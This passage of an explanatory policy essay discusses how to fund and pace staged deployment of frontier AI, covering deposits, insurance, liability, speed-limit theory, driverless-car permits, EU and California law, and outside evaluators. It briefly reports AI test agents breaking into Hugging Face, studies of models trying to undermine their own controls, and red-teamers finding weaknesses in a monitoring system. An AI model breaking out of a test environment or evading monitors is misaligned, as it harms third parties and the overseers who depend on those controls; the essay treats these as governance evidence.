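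| Stage | Possible harm | Deposit | Share of harm covered | Value to society of cutting a 1% risk to 0.5% | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 security teams | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 50,000 programmers | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% | $50 million | $10 million |
| The public | $100 billion | $4 billion | 4% | $500 million | $20 million |

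The deposit doubles at each stage, but the share of the possible harm it covers falls from 100% to 4%. By the public release, the developer would refuse to spend $30 million on a precaution worth $500 million to society. To prevent this, the rules should fix the share that every deposit must cover, not just require the deposit to grow.

American oil and gas companies have worked under rules with this fault. They must post bonds to pay for plugging wells on federal land and cleaning up the sites. For decades, a company could cover all its federal wells nationwide with one $150,000 bond, a minimum the government set in 1951, so the bond money per well fell as the company drilled more. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bonds averaged $2,122 per well. Cleaning up a well cost about $20,000 in GAO's low-cost case and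 $145,000 in its high-cost case, so the average bond covered between 1.5% and 11% of the cost. A 2024 rule ended nationwide bonds and raised the minimum for a single lease to $150,000.

Coal mining shows the risk of letting a company back a promise with only its own general assets. Some states let financially strong coal companies "self-bond", which meant promising to restore the land without setting money aside. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt while they still had self-bonds outstanding. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office suggested that Congress consider ending the practice.

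The harm from a neglected well is also much easier to estimate than the harm from a new AI model. If regulators left bonds this low for a problem with known repair costs, they could easily do the same for AI. A developer would have a strong interest in a low estimate, because if assessors put a stage's potential harm at $2 billion, then $2 billion of coverage looks sufficient even if the stage could cause $10 billion of harm.

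### The cost of tying up money

A large deposit is expensive even if the developer gets all of it back. If the developer's investors want a 12% return and the escrow account earns 4%, a $10 billion deposit costs $800 million a year. That is eight times the expected harm from a 1% risk of causing $10 billion in damage. Large companies could bear this cost more easily than small ones, so the rule might leave only a few very large companies developing AI.

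The cost also adds to the pressure on the people who decide whether deployment moves to the next stage. Ending the waiting period six months early would save the developer $400 million, so someone other than the developer should set its length. A guarantee from a bank or insurer would tie up less of the developer's money. The guarantor would also want to examine the risk, which could help if it had the expertise.

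A full deposit can be far too strict when the harm is huge but very unlikely. If a stage had a 0.001% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 million, but the deposit would cost $8 billion a year. Few developers could pay that, and the public might lose a valuable product over a tiny risk. A smaller deposit with a strict limit on the probability of harm would make more sense, but only if someone can tell a 0.001% chance from a 1% chance.

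### Insurers are leaving

Companies usually cover large risks with insurance, but insurers are retreating from AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, only 3% of the $10 billion in the example. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

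Insurers normally rely on only a few customers making claims at a time, but a fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of customers at once. Insurers also know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI.

Staged release can make AI risk harder for insurers to price. CSIS cites an analysis by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which found that restricted releases such as Mythos Preview's left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Limiting the first stage to a few users keeps most people from doing harm with the model, but also from studying it. A developer who wants insurance for a wider release could give the insurers' testers access during the first stage.

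OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly both considered insuring themselves through a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive can help manage ordinary claims, but if the parent supplies its money, the developer has no more to lose than before. Such a captive resembles the coal companies' self-bonds, except that the money sits in a separate account.

Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell catastrophe bonds would suggest that investors think the risk is higher than developers have assumed. But investors might also decline to buy because they can't assess the risk, or because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. In either case, a gate that required full cover would stay closed for reasons that had little to do with the safety of the next stage.

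### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Even if developers could buy enough cover, insurance would reduce risk only if insurers rewarded careful developers. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff doubt that they would, based on the record of cyber insurance. According to CSIS's summary of their work, these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow security demands and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have financed further attacks.

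*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) is more hopeful. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in the answer, but gives some good examples. Car insurers funded crash-test ratings, and cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one per 20,000.

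The nuclear example shows that insurers can sometimes price a rare danger with little data. But a reactor runs for decades on nearly the same design, while developers replace AI models every few months. An insurer would have to estimate the risk again at each stage, often within weeks.

Trout also describes how insurance can suppress the evidence that staging needs. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings might have proved negligence. The insurers may have paid less as a result, but the customers learned less about how to prevent the next attack. In a staged scheme, the rules for returning a deposit should therefore require the developer to disclose every investigation into the stage.

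The disagreement is partly about when insurance reduces harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that it does so when customers had too little reason to be careful without it and the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Judgment-proof AI developers, which could not pay the damages they might owe, clearly meet the first condition. To meet the second, Trout recommends a narrow requirement that the major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. Trout would also ban the use of captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

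Like shared liability, a mutual would give rivals a reason to inspect one another, and its staff could build expertise over many stages. But its owners would share an interest in lenient standards, since each would soon want to pass a gate of its own. The mutual would be more credible if outsiders set the minimum cover and could see its risk estimates.

### Deciding when the money is due

Any deposit or bond needs a rule for when it pays out, and each kind of rule has a drawback. Reti and Weil point out that court rulings are accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows fast payment but may be a poor sign of real harm. A rule based on losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about whose model was to blame, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

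Slow payment is a particular problem for staged deployment. If a stage lasts three months and a lawsuit takes three years, the escrow agent must either hold the money through many later stages or return it before anyone knows whether victims are owed compensation. Reti and Weil suggest freezing the money when a measurable event occurs and letting a court decide later who gets it. In a staged deployment, the same event could also bar the developer from moving to the next stage while the dispute continued.

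Developers can dispute measurable events too. If the rule were "a test agent reaches an outside computer", a developer could blame a contractor's faulty set-up. The rule should apply regardless of who was at fault, and the developer could then recover the money from the contractor.

### Harm that money cannot repair

No payment can compensate for millions of deaths, and after a permanent loss of human control there might be no courts to order one. The threat of losing a deposit adds little deterrence in such cases, because the developer would lose everything in the catastrophe anyway. Money can therefore influence the decision to deploy only if the developer has to pay before any catastrophe happens.

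In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of the catastrophe-bond proposal, suggested that courts award punitive damages on top of compensation when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. The amount would reflect the disaster that the developer had risked and could never have paid for.

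Suppose a dangerous system causes w warnings for each catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do harm H. If the developer pays H/w per warning, its expected cost equals the expected harm. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the payment is $1 billion per warning if there are 1,000 warnings per catastrophe. If there are only ten, it is $100 billion per warning, and the developer may again be judgment-proof. The method provides no deterrence for dangers that give no warnings.

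Courts would also have to estimate w, which even developers rarely know. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages of ten times the compensation or more will rarely be constitutional, although judges may also consider the harm that could have happened. A developer who faces a $1 billion penalty for a warning also has a strong reason to hide it. Courts could reduce the penalty for developers who report promptly and raise it sharply for those who conceal a warning, but this works only if outsiders have a good chance of discovering the concealment.

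California is now testing a different legal response to a near miss. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The claims rest on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

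The break-in did too little damage for ordinary compensation to cost a company of OpenAI's size much. It also would not clearly have met any threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power to defend the AI community, but according to CSIS, OpenAI had not agreed. Bonta's suit could cost OpenAI more than the damage it caused, because the remedies depend mainly on how the company behaved and what it earned.

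Neither profits nor civil penalties measure how large a catastrophe the developer risked. A company that made no profit from a reckless test would have none to give up, however dangerous the test. A judge's order to change how OpenAI tests its models could reduce the risk more, but it might come many stages later. When harm can't be repaired, payments can at best support direct limits on the risk of each stage or on the speed of development.

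## Outside control of the pace

A regulator can limit how fast a developer expands without putting a price on the harm. Economists have worked out conditions under which such a limit is the best rule available. California has used one on driverless cars, but most AI laws don't include one.

### A speed limit for a technology

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator and a developer who knows at least as much about a new technology as the regulator does. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody is sure which. The developer bears less of the harm than society does, or takes an outsized share of the gains.

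People can learn about the technology by scaling it up. They can also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear at any scale. Waiting delays the benefits, but scaling up may expose people to a dangerous technology that, in the model, nobody can scale back down.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator caps the scale in each period and may raise the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the developer pays nothing and can go as slowly as it likes. To find the right cap, the regulator works out what scale it would choose if it ran the project itself, using only the information it has.

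Suppose a developer can release a system on a small or a large scale, and that the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe system is worth $1 billion a year to society at the small scale and $10 billion at the large one. A dangerous system costs society $1 billion or $100 billion a year. The developer receives all the gains and bears a tenth of the losses. After a year, everybody learns whether the system is safe. (All these numbers are invented.)

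| Plan | Expected value to society over two years | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 |
| Small release in both years | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Large release at once | −$24 billion | $12 billion |
| Small release, then a large one if the system is safe | $8.4 billion | $8.8 billion |

Without outside limits, the developer chooses the large release. Society gets the best result in the table under a speed limit that allows only the small release in the first year, and the large one afterwards if the evidence is good.

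A first-year tax of $4 billion on large releases would also change this developer's mind. But a developer that bore none of the losses would expect $16 billion from the large release and $8.8 billion from waiting, so it would pay the tax and go ahead. The cap works on both developers, so the regulator doesn't need to know which one it faces.

### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem in *Technology Speed Limits* is that no rule gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the developer privately knows and however lopsided its interests are. The developer might know nothing the regulator doesn't, so the regulator can't guarantee more than it would achieve by running the project itself. Under the speed limit, society always does at least that well.

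Because a developer cares less about harm than society does, it stays below the cap only when it has reason to fear that the system is dangerous, and then society benefits from the delay too. In the example, a developer whose private tests showed that the system was dangerous would lose $0.1 billion a year on the small release. It would therefore release nothing, and society would avoid a loss of $1 billion a year.

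The second theorem is that, of the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to switch to a different rule later. If the regulator also paid developers a bonus for reaching the cap, a developer with worrying private evidence might expand anyway to collect the bonus. The regulator could then get a better result by cancelling the bonus halfway through, so nobody should expect it to keep to the original rule.

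This doesn't protect the cap from lobbying, because the model's regulator wants only what is best for society. The other assumptions are also strong:

- There is one developer, and the regulator can measure its scale and enforce the cap perfectly.
- The developer knows everything that the regulator knows.
- Both start with the same estimate of the danger. A developer who is simply too optimistic might push up to the cap despite bad news.
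- Scale can't be reversed, and the second theorem also requires a limited number of possible scales.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the results to a technology that people can make safer over time, as long as it is no easier to make safe at larger scales. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

A speed limit also doesn't necessarily bound the risk, because the regulator sets it to maximise expected value. Suppose the first year's evidence reveals only half of all dangerous systems, and a dangerous large release costs $50 billion a year instead of $100 billion. After a clean first year, the chance of danger is still 11%, but the large release is now worth an expected $3.3 billion a year, so the regulator would allow it. A regulator who wanted to keep the probability of catastrophe below 1% would have to add that as a separate condition.

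### Learning by waiting or by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises productivity growth in many sectors but may turn out to be disastrous. Society learns about the danger over time, and it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In the model, companies move too fast because they don't bear all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough.

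By contrast, Joshua Gans argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that if regulators discover harms only when people use AI in the real world, delaying its use also delays finding them. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

Which side is right depends on the kind of harm. The liver failure in the fialuridine trial took thirteen weeks to appear, and treating more patients sooner would only have injured more of them. But if a system with 200 users produces one warning every ten years, regulators will learn almost nothing by keeping it at that size. Gans's argument is strongest for harms that are frequent, visible and repairable, and weakest for published model weights, which nobody can recall.

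Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covered only learning by doing, and found that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments gives the best worst-case result. It compares this to a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a regulator lets companies test a product within set limits. The paper also explains that a regulator can't just ask the developer how dangerous the technology is, because the developer has little incentive to answer truthfully if the two disagree about how far to develop it.

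### California's permits for driverless cars

In California, public agencies decide when a company may move to the next stage of deploying self-driving cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

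On 10 August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Until then, Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city. San Francisco officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The next day, the DMV partly restricted the deployment that another agency had approved. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 at night during its investigation, and Cruise agreed.

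On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety.

The accident rate alone would hardly have justified the DMV's response. Cruise reported more than 5 million driverless miles, and human drivers would have had about one serious-injury crash over that distance, at the rate Waymo gives for its cities. The car's behaviour after the impact was more revealing because it showed that the software could fail to recognise a person trapped underneath. The DMV treated that one event as a warning and acted without waiting for statistics.

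The DMV still depended on Cruise for evidence. It said Cruise had at first shown it only the video up to the initial stop, but Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing the whole recording clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

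Waymo still needs the DMV's approval to extend its driverless service to new parts of California. In 2025, the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. It also proposed new powers to restrict a fleet's size, area or speed without suspending the permit. If the cars drive 50,000 miles without a particular failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about one such failure per 17,000 miles. That much testing would reveal whether the cars often block fire engines, but it would provide almost no evidence about the rate of deaths. The new powers may matter more, because an official who can impose a small restriction doesn't have to choose between ignoring a warning and shutting the company down.

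### What AI law requires at a gate

European law comes closest to a legal gate for advanced AI. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must set criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and apply them to each large-scale danger they identify. If the risk is unacceptable, they promise not to proceed with development, release or use until they have reduced it. But the developer writes the criteria and is the first to judge whether the risk meets them. It must send a report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model, and doesn't have to wait for an answer.

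Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are weaker before a model's release. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is therefore uncertain whether the Commission could stop a dangerous internal test or training run, such as the one in which the Hugging Face break-in began.

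California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a stage outsiders would otherwise not see.

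SB 53 lets a developer change its own framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law enforces whatever limit the company currently has. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing power about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

In the United States, federal review before release has relied on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in 2024 to let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine major models before release. Those agreements gave the centre no veto. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was separate from the agreements and came only after the model's release.

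| Arrangement | What it requires before the next stage | Can an outside authority stop that stage? |
|---|---|---|
| California's driverless permits | Approval from the DMV, and from the utilities commission for paid rides | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's own finding that the risk is acceptable | Not under the Code alone |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and safeguards, but no advance approval | Yes, by restricting or recalling a model on the market |
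| California's SB 53 | A published framework and a report on the model | No, the state can only seek fines |
| 2024 US testing agreements | Access for government testers | No |
| US order on Fable 5, June 2026 | Nothing set out beforehand | Yes, and it did |

California's driverless permits are the only arrangement in the table that requires an authority's approval before deployment can proceed. Where AI laws let an authority stop a model, the authority has to notice the danger and act, often after the model's release.

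### Who checks the evidence

To act in time, an authority needs to know what is happening inside the company. The most thorough outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

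METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement used a combined index of benchmarks and gave 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

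Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling, and these figures fall on both sides of it. Whether a gate with that threshold stayed open would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. It would close if the developer had to show that it was below the threshold, and stay open if a regulator had to show that the developer was above it.

Anthropic's wording in August had made its position look clearer than it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public Risk Report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration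 of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The press repeated the public version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

METR still considered the catastrophic risk low, so the report misled readers more about the pace than about the danger. But a regulator limiting the pace of AI development needs to know what that pace is. At double speed, developers make as much progress during an eleven-week assessment as they used to make in five months.

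Access to unreleased models clearly improved the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

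The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. That is a good reason not to publish it, since helping rivals move faster could itself raise the risk, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

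### Reviewers inside the company

Reviewers usually work on terms the developer must agree to. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had worked only from Anthropic's own report.

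Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

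The assessors will examine some of the evidence that OpenAI's gates rely on. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because it will study what happens inside models during training mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

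| Review | What the reviewers could use | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model and its raw written reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had |
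| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI against misquotation, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation when an employee's worry is hardest to prove from documents.

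According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. In a staged scheme, though, the next stage should also wait for the fix. Otherwise, it could begin while only the company and its assessors know of the problem.

Outside reviewers find problems that staff have missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and discovered several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same result. Yet these reviewers have no formal say in whether the next stage goes ahead. Their influence depends on a developer that is willing to listen or an authority that can act on what they publish.

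### Objections to a limit on pace

The most direct objection is that people die and money is lost because of delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo concede that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature, because people had learned a great deal from stronger systems without significant harm. They wrote this in their 2 June 2026 version, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in makes a safe record up to June less reassuring, though the damage was limited and doesn't prove them wrong.

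How much delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible harm. In the two-year example, the speed limit is better than an immediate large release if a dangerous system would cost society more than $19 billion a year at the large scale. Below that, the lost benefits outweigh the harm prevented. People who expect AI to do only moderate, repairable harm are therefore consistent in opposing a limit, and the argument with them should be about what harm to expect.

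Another worry is that regulators are too weak or too slow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites research finding that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively. It also warns of *ossification*, in which changing a rule becomes so burdensome that the rule falls out of date. In the two-year example, a regulator who never raised the first cap would leave society with $1.2 billion instead of $8.4 billion.

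This is a serious problem for a rule that has to adapt. Legislators could reduce it by writing the conditions for raising or lowering the cap into the law, so that officials don't need a new rule at every stage. The DMV acted against Cruise within about three weeks of the accident because it already had the power to suspend permits. AISI's tests show that expertise is easier to build than critics sometimes suggest. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave an outside evaluator access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They did so voluntarily, but a regulator needs the same access even from developers that would rather refuse.

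Rivals abroad may also continue while domestic developers wait. Suppose a domestic and a foreign developer each have a 4% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 7.8%. A limit that cuts the domestic risk to 1% lowers the combined risk to 5% if the foreign developer changes nothing. If customers and researchers move abroad and the foreign risk rises to 6.9%, the benefit disappears. The effect of a national limit therefore depends on how rivals respond. A slower rival might even ease its pace if it no longer feared falling behind.

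A country can apply its limit to every company that sells there, as the EU does, although this won't cover a foreign developer's internal research. It could also loosen the limit whenever a foreign rival moves ahead, but that would bring back the moving baseline. Each country could then cite the other's latest model as its reason to accept more risk.

Developers could slow down together. Brinsa notes that in September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to do so. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that low bids would lead to unsafe work. A court could reject a similar safety argument from two AI companies that agreed to delay their next models.

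A legal limit on the pace would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government, not an agreement with its rivals. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. Until one exists, each company can pause on its own, and those that want a joint safety standard can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge the plan.
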